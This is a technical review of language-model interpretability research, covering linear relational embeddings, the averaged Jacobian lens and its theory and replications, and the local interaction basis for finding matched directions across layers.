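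The overlap suggests that the maps contain a lot of redundant information, and it turns out that they can be compressed drastically. On GPT-J, separate matrices for the 47 original relations have 788 million entries in total. The alternative is a tensor network, which builds all the matrices from a few shared parts. In the simpler of two designs, the matrix for a relation is

W = P(r₁T₁ + r₂T₂ + … + rₙTₙ)Q

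Q shrinks the subject's state from 4,096 numbers to perhaps 50, the small matrices T₁ to Tₙ transform it, and P expands the result back to full size. Only the weights r₁ to rₙ differ between relations, and a matrix shared by all relations computes them from a vector for each relation. With n = 8, the network has about 460,000 parameters. Networks with under a million parameters outperformed low-rank matrices that Christ and colleagues trained separately for each relation.

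Compressing known facts is easier than generalizing, though. For subjects left out of training, the mean score on the extended dataset was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always guessing the most common answer. The networks succeeded on entirely new relations only if training had included a very similar one. In arithmetic, however, a network trained on relations such as "number plus 6" produced maps for sums and differences it hadn't seen, with an accuracy of 0.96. These relations belong to a regular series, unlike a relation such as a person's father.

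This is only indirect evidence about Jacobians, because a map trained on true objects could learn any property that helps separate the right answers, even if the model doesn't use it. The swaps between capitals and largest cities are more direct evidence, but they cover only four relations.

If Jacobian maps also extract broad properties, that would help explain why they fail for some relations. Many people share a native language or a sport, but few in the dataset share a father, so a map for fathers has no common property to extract. This explanation fits capitals less well, because each capital belongs to one country. The maps may still work for capitals because much of what a model represents about a country involves its main cities.

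### Whether linearity depends on the model's internals

Two models could give identical predictions but arrange their hidden states differently, in which case a relation might be linear in one and not the other. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, proved that under certain conditions this can't happen. Let f(s) be the final-layer state after a text s, and f(sq) the state after the same text followed by a question q. In the simplest case, the question is linear if there is a matrix A and a vector a such that, for every text s,

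f(sq) = Af(s) + a

Now take a second model that gives every token the same probability after every text, and call its states g(s). Suppose that both models have hidden states of the same size, and that the states and the differences between unembedding vectors span every dimension. An earlier theorem then guarantees an invertible matrix M with f(s) = Mg(s) for all texts. Substituting this into the equation gives

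g(sq) = M⁻¹f(sq) = (M⁻¹AM)g(s) + M⁻¹a

so the question is linear in the second model too, with a different matrix. Marconato and colleagues extend this to models of different sizes, and to states with directions that never affect the output. Two models with the same predictions can differ in any way along such directions, including nonlinearly. The general theorem therefore requires that the linear relation involve only directions that do affect the output.

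The theorem doesn't identify which relations are linear, but it suggests that this depends on the probabilities a model has learned, which fits the evidence that training data matters. However, the theorem applies only to models with exactly the same vocabulary and predictions, and no two independently trained models match that closely. It also concerns the final layer and all possible texts, whereas an LRE starts from a middle layer and has to work only for one kind of subject, such as musicians.

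Valer and colleagues designed their probe to test this definition, so it reads only the state after a sentence, without the question. They found large differences between models. On the language of a sentence, the probe agreed almost perfectly with Llama 3.1 8B, but its agreement with the smaller Gemma 2 2B was only 0.62. On whether a sentence was true, agreement was above 0.9 for both models.

The layer also matters. In Llama, the probe predicted answers about language and tense well from early layers, but its accuracy on truth and subjectivity didn't peak until the middle layers. Changes in wording had smaller effects. Asking about the sentence's language in Italian instead of English lowered agreement by about 7 points out of 100 for Llama. For Gemma, asking in Spanish or Italian lowered it by 12.5 points on average. Llama's results were stable whether the answer options for the truth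 question were "True" and "False", "Valid" and "Invalid", or "Yes" and "No". Gemma's varied, especially in early layers.

A linear fit also doesn't require the model's answers to be correct. When Llama classified sentences as fact or opinion, it was slightly less accurate than always choosing the more common label. But the probe's agreement with Llama's answers was still 0.88, so even the mistakes were largely predictable from the sentence's state.

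A question can also be linear for the trivial reason that the model's answer hardly changes. Valer and colleagues detect this with a collapse score:

collapse = 1 − H(average probabilities) + average of H(probabilities)

H is entropy, scaled to run from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for an even split. If a model is always certain and answers "yes" to half the sentences and "no" to the rest, the first entropy is 1, the second is 0 and the score is 0. If it always answers "yes" with certainty, both entropies are 0 and the score is 1. A model that is evenly split on every sentence also scores 1. Gemma scored 0.91 on fact versus opinion, so a good linear fit there would mean very little.

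### When the score misleads

The same problem affects LREs. The map for universities scores 0.59 on OLMo-3-7B, no better than a map that produced "University" for everyone. The relation has 69 different answers, but the model's first token is "University" for 59% of the people.

Parents' names also often share a first token, which should inflate their scores, if anything. The maps still score only 0.07, which makes the evidence that they fail stronger.

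If a relation has two evenly split answers, a map that always gives the same answer is right about half the time. The map for the gender of names scores 0.53 on OLMo-3-7B, from a list of only 19 names, so it may capture nothing about them. The entity lens is also least reliable for relations with very few or very many possible answers. Its score underestimates faithfulness by 0.29 for the gender of names, 0.26 for universities and 0.24 for continents, and overestimates it by 0.38 for fathers and 0.26 for CEOs. Rohweder and colleagues think a map with only a handful of possible answers can be right even if none of them is prominent.

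Surnames cause a different kind of error. For Rolf Thommessen, whom the dataset lists as an actor, the entity lens's top token is the beginning of "whistleblower" or "whistleblowing", probably because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its whistleblowing service. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens gives words that fit a Brazilian rabbi, Henry Sobel. For the star rho01 Cnc, it gives words about machining and manufacturing, because CNC also stands for computer-controlled machine tools. The last few tokens of a name seem to dominate, so the lens may be reading out facts about somebody else. This may affect an LRE less, because seven or eight other actors or stars come before the name in its prompt. That could be one reason the lens and the LRE disagree so often about individual facts.

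Rohweder and colleagues recommend scoring complete answers and checking which person or thing a model associates with each name. Averaging over all of an object's tokens, as Chanin and colleagues do, partly addresses the first recommendation, but it doesn't help if the hidden state represents the wrong Sobel.

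## Averaging Jacobians over many texts to read hidden states

An LRE approximates how a model answers one question about one kind of subject, and researchers have to choose that question in advance. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic avoid this choice by computing Jacobians from a middle layer to the end of the model on a thousand unrelated texts and averaging them into a single matrix for that layer. Multiplying a hidden state by this matrix and unembedding the result gives a ranked list of words that such a state tends to make the model say, either next or later in the text. This readout is called the Jacobian lens. Averaging over such different contexts could easily have produced noise, and researchers still disagree about why it doesn't.

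### One matrix for every context

Write h for the hidden state at position t after some layer, and z′ for the final-layer state at position t′, which is either t itself or a later position. The matrix for that layer is

J = mean of ∂z′/∂h

where the mean runs over all such pairs of positions in a thousand texts of 128 tokens each. A backward pass can start from the same entry of the final state at every position at once, so the effects on all later positions arrive already added together. For texts of equal length, the total differs from the average over pairs only by a constant factor, which has no effect on the readout:

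lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

Here U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's final normalization, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model used in most of the experiments, Gurnee and colleagues stop one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

Several older methods have the same form but use a different matrix. One of them, the tuned lens, trains an affine map for each layer to match the model's final predictions.

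| Method | Matrix | Constant | Source of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Identity | None | No fitting |
| Tuned lens | Trained | Trained | The model's predictions on ordinary text |
| LRE | Mean Jacobian times β | Mean of the constants | Eight prompts about one relation |
| Jacobian lens | Mean Jacobian | None | A thousand unrelated texts |

The lens doesn't need a slope factor, since normalization removes the size of Jh. Leaving out the constant, which steers an LRE towards capitals or instruments, matters more. Without it, Jh is the response that the average slope predicts when the whole hidden state is treated as a displacement from zero, not an estimate of the final state. That response includes the effect of whatever the hidden state has in common with most others.

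The matrix also assigns a direction to every token. If w is the token's row of U, its score before normalization is

w · (Jh) = (Jᵀw) · h

so v = Jᵀw is the token's lens direction at that layer. Its dot product with a hidden state measures how strongly the state favours the word. It is also the direction in which a small step raises the token's average score fastest.

### What the readouts contain

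A small reproduction in *J-Space* (2026) compares the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open 34-layer model from Google, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top token from layer 22 to layer 24, before words for body parts replace it. With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26.

Words can also appear in the lens readouts in the order of a calculation's steps. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the readouts, 21 reaches the top rank about 71% of the way through the network, 42 reaches it about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 reaches it only in the last few layers.

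Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt for which they already knew an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens found the concept most reliably in all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step facts and word associations, but large on arithmetic, poetry, typos and prompts in other languages. The tuned lens came last and almost never found the concept on associations and poetry. It tends to show the model's final output instead of the intermediate steps. When a prompt asks for the colour of a planet that it only describes, for example, the tuned lens gives "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, while the Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red".

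The ranking reverses when the task is to predict the model's actual next token. The tuned lens is best at every layer, and the Jacobian lens is worst through most of the network. How well a linear map predicts the output is therefore a poor guide to whether it reveals intermediate steps.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains how a trained map differs from a derivative in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited. A trained map learns what usually follows when a state contains "basketball", including every association that later layers will add. A derivative describes the effect of adding slightly more "basketball" to the state. That change is too small to trigger the further processing, so the derivative stays closer to what the state contains now.

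The exact way the average is computed matters little. Gurnee and colleagues tried using medians instead of means, freezing the attention patterns, and counting only effects on the same position or only effects on later ones. Freezing attention somewhat strengthened the effect of removing a lens direction, and the other changes made small differences. Nanda notes, however, that the versions restricted to a single position only mildly beat the logit lens, so most of the gain seems to come from including words the model might output later. Averaging over ten texts was enough to beat both older lenses, and using a thousand brought modest improvements.

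The lens fails in roughly the first third of the network, where its readouts are mostly noise. Either the early layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or they do and the average slope across so many layers is too inaccurate to reveal it. Gurnee and colleagues leave this open, but one of their experiments suggests that the model itself changes around that depth. They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state moved gradually from one country to the other. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly. The slope at either country is therefore nearly zero in these later layers and would badly underestimate the change to the other, as in the tanh example.

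Other failures come from the vocabulary. The lens can only show concepts that have their own token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no common name may not appear at all. The list of top words also doesn't show how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a state that represents a spider with eight legs or from one that merely contains all three ideas. At some positions, the top words make no sense to human readers, and nobody has worked out why.

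### Swapping and removing lens directions

A word in a readout may be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two concepts inside the hidden state. Let v₁ and v₂ be the lens directions for "spider" and "ant". The part of h that lies in the plane of these two vectors can be written as c₁v₁ + c₂v₂. The swap exchanges the two coefficients:

h_new = h + (c₂ − c₁)v₁ + (c₁ − c₂)v₂

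If c₁ is 5 and c₂ is 1, they become 1 and 5, and everything outside the plane stays the same. After this swap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 6 instead of 8.

Edits based on an LRE use the inverse of a Jacobian. The inverse has to be low-rank because inverting divides by the gains, which amplifies weak directions. Lens directions use the transpose, which multiplies by the gains, so weak directions contribute little and there is no rank to choose.

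On 50 two-step questions like the one about spiders, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts takes effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the model's depth, as one would expect if the model computes the answer from the concept. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the direction for "spider" already contains some "8" and the swap simply replaces one answer with another.

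A harder test applies the same swap to several different questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" should change the capital, the language and the continent. Over 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap gave the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Success depended strongly on how much of the original concept's lens direction the hidden state already contained. The model may therefore represent small numbers along directions other than those of the number tokens, or may compute with them in some other way.

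To see how much of a concept the lens captures, Gurnee and colleagues also estimated concept directions without it, from averages of hidden states. They split each direction into a combination of a few lens directions, at most 25, and a remainder. They then ran the swaps with each part:

| Test | Lens directions | Lens part of the independent direction | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different word enters the top five when the model names what it was thinking of | 88% | 59% | 5% |
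| The answer to a two-step question changes as intended | 60% | 61% | 28% |

The lens part accounts for only 6 to 7% of the variance in the first test and typically 10 to 15% in the second, yet it produces most of the effect. The remainder's 28% falls to 6% if one holds the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, so the remainder seems to act mainly by causing later layers to write the concept back in lens form. Some of the lens part's advantage follows from the definition of lens directions as the ones that affect future words. But the definition doesn't guarantee that "ant" will lead to 6, because that requires later layers to do something further with the concept.

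The lens can show a fact without showing the representation of it that the model uses. When the text was in Spanish, replacing "Spanish" with "French" made Sonnet 4.5 name French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the text, it still wrote in Spanish. The model can also use a fact that doesn't appear in the lens. It has to track line length to break lines at the right width, but numbers appear in the readouts only when a question makes it report the length or reason about it.

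Removing lens directions has similarly selective effects. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active directions at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions dropped to almost zero. Multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage were nearly unaffected, while translation and summarization fell well below the level of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell much less if the model wrote out its steps.

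Because the model uses these representations both to report and to reason, the researchers compare them to the global workspace, which in one theory of the brain makes some information available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the theory, largely accept the comparison, with caveats, but Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long consider the case inconclusive.

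### Replications on open models

Anthropic's code and ready-made lenses for dozens of open models are public, so others can check the results without access to Claude. Nanda reports replicating the core claims on Qwen3.6-27B, a model from Alibaba. On some prompts, though, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so those prompts provide weaker evidence that the model uses the intermediate concept to reach its answer.

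In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) reran eleven families of experiments on the same model. The swap across several questions succeeded in 42% of trials, close to the original 40%. Swaps on two-step questions succeeded in 52%, although the model answered only 63% of these questions correctly without intervention. Removing the direction of a concept in the question left 72% of correct answers intact, whereas removing an unrelated word's direction never changed an answer.

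Other results did not replicate on Qwen. Gurnee and colleagues added a lens direction to Claude's hidden states on a user's message and found that Claude could usually name the concept when asked whether it detected an injected thought. On Qwen, the highest-ranked injected concept reached only rank 173 in the model's output. Asking Qwen to think of an absent concept also had no measurable effect on the readouts.

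Wang and Reid's explanation of this last failure overstates what the lens misses. They argue that content that isn't influencing the output adds nothing to the Jacobian, so the lens cannot distinguish an unused concept from an absent one. But J comes from other texts, so a direction that usually affects the output stays readable even when it has no effect in the current prompt, as with "Spanish" when the model merely continues a passage. The lens misses only content in a form that rarely affects later words in any text.

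### What survives the average

Suppose the Jacobian is a diagonal matrix with entries (1, 1) in one context and (1, −1) in another. The average has entries (1, 0). A step along the second axis has a strong effect in both contexts, but the effects are opposite, so they cancel in the average. The average also has a singular value of 0, although both singular values of each original matrix are 1. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, found this kind of mismatch in four open language models, where the singular values of the average Jacobian looked unlike those of the individual Jacobians.

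They split the effect that the average Jacobian assigns to a direction v, the length of Jv, into three factors:

‖Jv‖ = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

The magnitude is the average size of the effect over all positions and contexts. Lag coherence measures how much of it remains after averaging over later positions within each context, and context coherence how much of that remains after averaging over contexts. In an example with two contexts and two later positions, a unit step along v might change one output by these amounts:

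| | One position later | Two positions later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Context B | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The magnitude is 3, the average of the four effects ignoring signs. The averages within the two contexts are 1 and −3. Their sizes average 2, so the lag coherence is 2/3. With signs included, they average −1, which has size 1, so the context coherence is 1/2. The product, 3 × 2/3 × 1/2, is 1, the size of the overall average.

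The lens therefore favours directions whose effects are large, persist over many positions and have the same meaning in different contexts. It is more likely to pick up a document's topic than a word's part of speech. This fits the experiments in which Claude thinks about citrus fruit while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens shows "orange", a concept that stays the same from word to word. Token directions have the same bias because each one is a mixture of J's input singular vectors weighted by their gains.

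None of the three factors involves how much the hidden states vary. In the diagonal example, the lens keeps the first axis even if real hidden states vary little along it and enormously along the second. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the directions the average Jacobian weights most heavily can account for anywhere from almost none to almost all of the variance. This result is consistent with the finding that the few active lens directions never explain more than 10% of the variance in Claude's hidden states, but doesn't predict it.

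The three-factor formula is an identity, so it would hold for any set of matrices. To get testable predictions, Ostrow and colleagues generated sequences from hidden variables whose properties they controlled, calculated each variable's coherence in an ideal predictor, and trained two-layer transformers on the sequences. In one test, three variables moved around a ring of eight states at 0, 2 or 4 steps per token. The fastest jumped to the opposite side each time, so its effects at successive positions nearly cancelled. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in every training run at the first layer, and in all but one at the second. The predicted order also held when the variables differed in how long they persisted, or in how often another token reversed their meaning.

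The sizes were less accurate. For a variable whose meaning was reversed half the time, context coherence should have been zero, but it was much higher in the trained transformers. They may have learned to undo the reversal before the point where the lens reads the state. Ostrow and colleagues tested only toy models, so nobody yet knows how well the three factors predict which concepts the lens finds in a large model.

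The theory also suggests looking for what the lens misses by multiplying the effects at later positions by alternating signs, instead of weighting them equally. Effects of 1, −1, 1, −1 then add up, while constant effects cancel. More generally, Ostrow and colleagues multiply the effect τ positions later by exp(−iωτ), where ω is the rate of alternation to look for. On the ring task, each choice of ω brought out the variable that moved at the matching speed.

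### Average slope and best-fitting line

Another account treats the lens as a regression that nobody had to run. Let F be the rest of the model, as a function of one hidden state h. The affine map that predicts F(h) with the least squared error has the slope

W = Cov(F(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov stands for covariance. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, point out that by a result called Stein's lemma, this equals the average Jacobian if h follows a Gaussian distribution, the multivariate bell curve. F can be as curved as one likes, provided it is differentiable and doesn't grow too fast.

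The proof uses integration by parts. Let s(h) be the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density at h. Then for any smooth distribution that falls off fast enough,

mean of J(h) = −mean of F(h)s(h)ᵀ

If h is Gaussian with mean μ, then s(h) = −Cov(h)⁻¹(h − μ), and the average Jacobian equals the regression slope W. For any other distribution, s(h) has an additional term r(h), and W differs from the average Jacobian by the mean of (F(h) − mean of F)r(h)ᵀ.

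The function tanh(2s) shows how much the distribution of inputs matters. If s is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average slope and the regression slope are both 0.73. But if all the inputs are near −1 or 1, as in the earlier example of why an LRE needs a slope factor, the average slope is about 0.14 and the regression slope is about 0.96. The normal distribution puts many inputs in the steep middle of the function, where the two clusters have none.

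Ostrow and colleagues object to the argument because hidden states in transformers are far from Gaussian. Their distributions have heavy tails, and a few of their entries are orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

Even with Gaussian states, the average Jacobian can differ from a regression, because the final state depends on hidden states at many positions. The lens measures the effect of changing one of these states while the others at that layer stay fixed. A regression on one state also picks up the influence of any others that vary with it. If the output is x + z, and z always equals x, the derivative with respect to x is 1 but the regression slope is 2. Neighbouring words in a text are strongly related, so this gap could be large. The tuned lens is also a fitted map, though it minimizes a different error. Its very different readouts are another reason to doubt that an average Jacobian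 is a close substitute for regression.

Yan and colleagues find that in Qwen3-8B, both the nonlinear error and the gap caused by non-Gaussian states are largest in the early layers, which may help explain why the lens fails there. But the total error they report is hard to interpret because it adds an error in predicted outputs to an error in slopes.

Their other finding doesn't depend on Stein's lemma. Most of the Jacobians between pairs of positions are small, and a few large ones dominate the average. The large ones mainly connect a position with itself or its close neighbours, or involve a few positions that affect, or depend on, many others. Yan and colleagues rebuilt the lens from selected pairs and counted the layers and positions where a known intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens. The scores are averages over six tasks:

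| Pairs in the average | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Largest 50% | 18.6 |
| Largest 20% | 22.1 |
| Largest 10% | 22.0 |
| Largest 1% | 16.5 |
| Same position only | 17.1 |
| Different positions only | 15.0 |

Discarding the smallest 80 or 90% of the Jacobians helps, which suggests that they mostly add noise, although scores on two-step questions fell slightly. The last two rows qualify Nanda's point about later words. Effects at later positions add something, but on this model they work less well than same-position effects when either is used alone.

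### Where the average loses a concept

For a single prompt, the Jacobian over a long stretch of layers is the product of the Jacobians over its parts, but this doesn't hold for averages. If each half of a stretch multiplies a direction by 1 in one context and by −1 in another, the full stretch multiplies it by 1 in both contexts. The full stretch then averages to 1, while each half averages to 0. The average Jacobian over a long stretch can therefore preserve a concept that the averages over its parts lose. An average can also lose a concept that every individual Jacobian preserves, as happens in each half here.

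Wang and Reid studied this in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. Ouro-2.6B passes each token through 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 repeats a block of four layers, which ran 16 times in these experiments. Wang and Reid treated each repetition as a separate set of layers and otherwise computed the lens in the usual way. Their example prompt asks about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, so the model has to represent Italy without reading the word.

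| Model and stretch | Layers | Cosine between predicted and actual state | "Italy" recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, middle to end | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, within one loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, from one loop into the next | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

On Qwen, the average Jacobian predicts the final state badly, and its top token matches the model's at only 2% of positions. The effects of most directions vary from prompt to prompt and cancel in the average, but "Italy" remains because its effect is consistent. Between Ouro's loops, the predicted state is closer to the real one, but "Italy" is lost. How well a linear map predicts the whole state is therefore a poor guide to whether it preserves a particular concept.

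Both loops of Ouro represent Italy, so the failure lies in the linear map between them. Ouro's training requires the state at the end of every loop to predict the next token directly. Wang and Reid think that each loop therefore converts its results into something close to words, and that the next loop rebuilds the concept nonlinearly. Huginn has no such requirement, and its lens works over only about two repetitions. However, "Tokyo", the answer to another question, is readable at every stage if one computes a new lens for each. Huginn also receives the original input again at every repetition. When Wang and Reid removed that input halfway through, the answer disappeared from the readouts within one repetition. The model seems to keep recomputing the concept from the input, which a slope from one state to a later one can't capture.

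Edits have the same limits. On Ouro, swapping a concept in the second loop alone changed the answer as intended in 21% of trials, because later loops often restored the original. Repeating the swap in all three remaining loops raised this to 38%. On Huginn, swapping within the last two or so repetitions worked exactly as well as also swapping earlier. These are only two models, and they differ in size and training as well as in how they loop, so the comparison can't establish which difference is responsible.

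## Finding matched directions in two layers from singular vectors

The Jacobian lens turns a Jacobian's outputs into words but does not make its inputs readable. Following a computation from one layer to the next requires useful directions for both inputs and outputs, chosen so that each input direction affects as few output directions as possible. Singular vectors do this perfectly for a single matrix, but a real layer's Jacobian differs for every input.

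### One matrix and many matrices

For example, a small MLP might have two ReLU neurons. The first reads x₁ and adds (3, 4) times its activation to the output, and the second reads x₂ and adds (0, 5) times its activation. While both inputs are positive, the Jacobian has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), so x₁ affects both outputs.

An input step of (1, 1) changes the output by (3, 9), and a step of (1, −1) changes it by (3, −1). The two steps are perpendicular, and so are the output changes. With these input and output directions as axes, each input coordinate affects exactly one output coordinate, with gains of 6.71 and 2.24. These directions are the singular vectors, and because the gains differ, no other perpendicular axes have this property.

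Some parts of a transformer really are fixed matrices. *From Weights to Concepts*, a 2026 paper, studies CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It applies singular value decomposition to the matrix that determines what an attention head copies. Each pair of singular vectors gives one direction that the head reads and one that it writes.

In the small MLP, however, the Jacobian changes when x₁ becomes negative. The first neuron switches off, leaving rows (0, 0) and (0, 5). A step of (1, 1) now changes the output by (0, 5), which is half of (3, 9) minus half of (3, −1). Each input direction therefore affects both output directions, and no perpendicular axes keep the connections separate in both Jacobians. Pairing the original inputs with (3, 4) and (0, 5) would keep them separate in both cases, but singular vectors cannot form this pairing because (3, 4) and (0, 5) are not perpendicular.

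### The local interaction basis

One could average the Jacobians and take the singular vectors of the result, but effects with opposite signs would cancel. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, instead stack the Jacobians from all inputs into one tall matrix. The input singular vectors of the stack are the eigenvectors of

M = mean of JᵀJ

which are the directions that M stretches without turning. In the earlier example of two diagonal Jacobians with entries (1, 1) and (1, −1), the average loses the second axis. JᵀJ is the identity in both cases, so M keeps it.

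The method, which the team developed at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, starts at the final layer. The features there are the principal components of the layer's states, meaning perpendicular directions ordered by how much the states vary along them. It then works backwards, with four steps at each earlier layer:

1. Subtract the mean state, rotate to the principal components, and drop those with almost no variance.
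2. Divide each remaining component by its standard deviation, so that they all have variance 1.
3. For every input in the dataset, compute the Jacobian from these rescaled components to the features already chosen for the next layer, and stack the results.
4. Rotate to the stack's input singular vectors, drop those with singular values near zero, and multiply each remaining feature by its singular value.

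The first step removes directions in which the states don't vary. The last step removes directions in which the states vary without affecting the next layer, and scales the others by how strongly they affect it. The rescaling in between gives the components equal variance, which keeps them uncorrelated under any rotation, so the second rotation doesn't undo the first.

Bushnaq and colleagues note that singular vectors are guaranteed to give the sparsest interactions only for a single input. Using singular vectors for the whole stack is a guess, and they haven't proved it optimal. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) points out that M also gives more weight to inputs with larger Jacobians. That study ranks directions in a physics model the same way, using 8,000 events, and keeps only the directions that reappear in separate data.

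### Why it works for a linear network

If every layer is linear, the Jacobian is the same for all inputs, and the method recovers the singular vectors of each weight matrix. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Let x be the rescaled state in the second-to-last layer, ignoring means, and let W be the matrix that takes it to the final layer, with singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ.

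The entries of x are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the covariance of the final states Wx is WWᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ. Their principal components are therefore the columns of U, which are also the output singular vectors of W. The final features are then

UᵀWx = ΣVᵀx

and their Jacobian with respect to x is ΣVᵀ. This makes M equal to VΣ²Vᵀ, so step 4 rotates by Vᵀ and multiplies by Σ. The features it produces are ΣVᵀx, exactly the same as those in the final layer. Each feature therefore connects to one feature in the next layer, with a weight of 1. The argument repeats for every earlier layer.

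### Tests on small networks and language models

This guarantee doesn't hold for nonlinear networks, so Bushnaq and colleagues compared the basis with ordinary principal components. They measured each connection's strength by multiplying the input feature's value by its average effect on the output feature as all the inputs go from zero to their actual values. They then removed as many of the weakest connections as possible without harming the model's performance.

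The first test used five small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Such models represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so researchers know roughly what features to expect. In all five models, the local interaction basis needed fewer connections across attention to keep accuracy above 99.9%. Across the MLP, it needed fewer in only three of the models.

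The new basis was better at leaving out irrelevant directions. Between attention and the MLP, the researchers found 14 principal components that received input but seemed to affect nothing later, compared with three features in the new basis. The new features were not reliably purer, though. Among the leading features and components, 74 features and 68 principal components had over 90% of their variance at a single frequency, but the whole difference came from one of the five models.

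The clearest success was on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The five classifiers each had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and were only about 47% accurate. The new basis needed fewer connections at every layer in all five. In the model examined most closely, 25 connections between each pair of layers kept accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

The basis also isolated a single direction at each layer for telling animals from vehicles, whereas principal components spread that distinction over several directions. The final-layer direction alone had an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the whole model. An AUROC of 0.932 means a 93.2% chance of ranking a random animal-vehicle pair correctly. The animal-or-vehicle label explained only 54% of the direction's variance, so Bushnaq and colleagues checked the direction by setting each image's value along it to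 the average for the image's true group. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This change gives the model part of the answer, but it would help only if the model uses the direction to tell the two groups apart.

The results on language models were much weaker. In GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer model from OpenAI, the first four features tracked a token's position in the text, which explained about 97% of their variance. Principal components also tracked position. Most of the other features the researchers examined had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but this pattern didn't explain its moderate activations.

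The connections were not much sparser in the new basis either. With either basis, removing 80 to 95% of them raised the model's prediction loss by 0.1, which is a large increase. The new basis had a small, noisy advantage in most MLP layers and some early attention layers. On TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, its connections were consistently sparser, possibly because the researchers could use more data.

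Bushnaq and colleagues still considered the language-model result negative. They reasoned that even removing 90% of connections instead of 80% would leave too many to reveal separate circuits in GPT-2 small. They wanted a basis that made the model easier to understand, and slightly fewer connections between unclear features would not do that.

### More features than dimensions

They suspect that the underlying assumption was wrong. A basis for GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream has only 768 directions, so it can hold at most 768 features. But a model may represent many more features than that if only a few are active at once, which is called superposition.

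For example, suppose three concepts correspond to directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. Whichever two axes we choose, at least one concept will be a mixture of both. If each concept affects a different later feature, at least one axis will also connect to several of those features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this problem because its dictionary can include all three directions separately. Jacobian SAEs also train such dictionaries to have sparse connections.

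### What the singular vectors look like in current models

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the full Jacobians of every layer in three models for 1,000 Wikipedia passages. One measure compares a layer's 64 strongest input directions with its 64 strongest output directions. The score is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about 0.02 if they are unrelated.

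| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

In the early layers of Llama and Gemma, the directions with the most effect are almost unrelated to the directions they affect. Fernando and Guitchounts call these layers rotation-dominated. The late layers are closer to symmetric, meaning they mostly stretch or shrink directions without turning them.

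Much of this symmetry comes from the residual stream, which passes each direction through unchanged. With the identity matrix subtracted from Llama's Jacobians, the score stayed below about 0.2 at every layer. Late layers look symmetric because their updates are small relative to what passes through unchanged.

They also emphasise that about 98% of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobians are complex, which indicates rotation. But about 99% of the eigenvalues of a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix are complex, so this figure alone is weak evidence about what training does.

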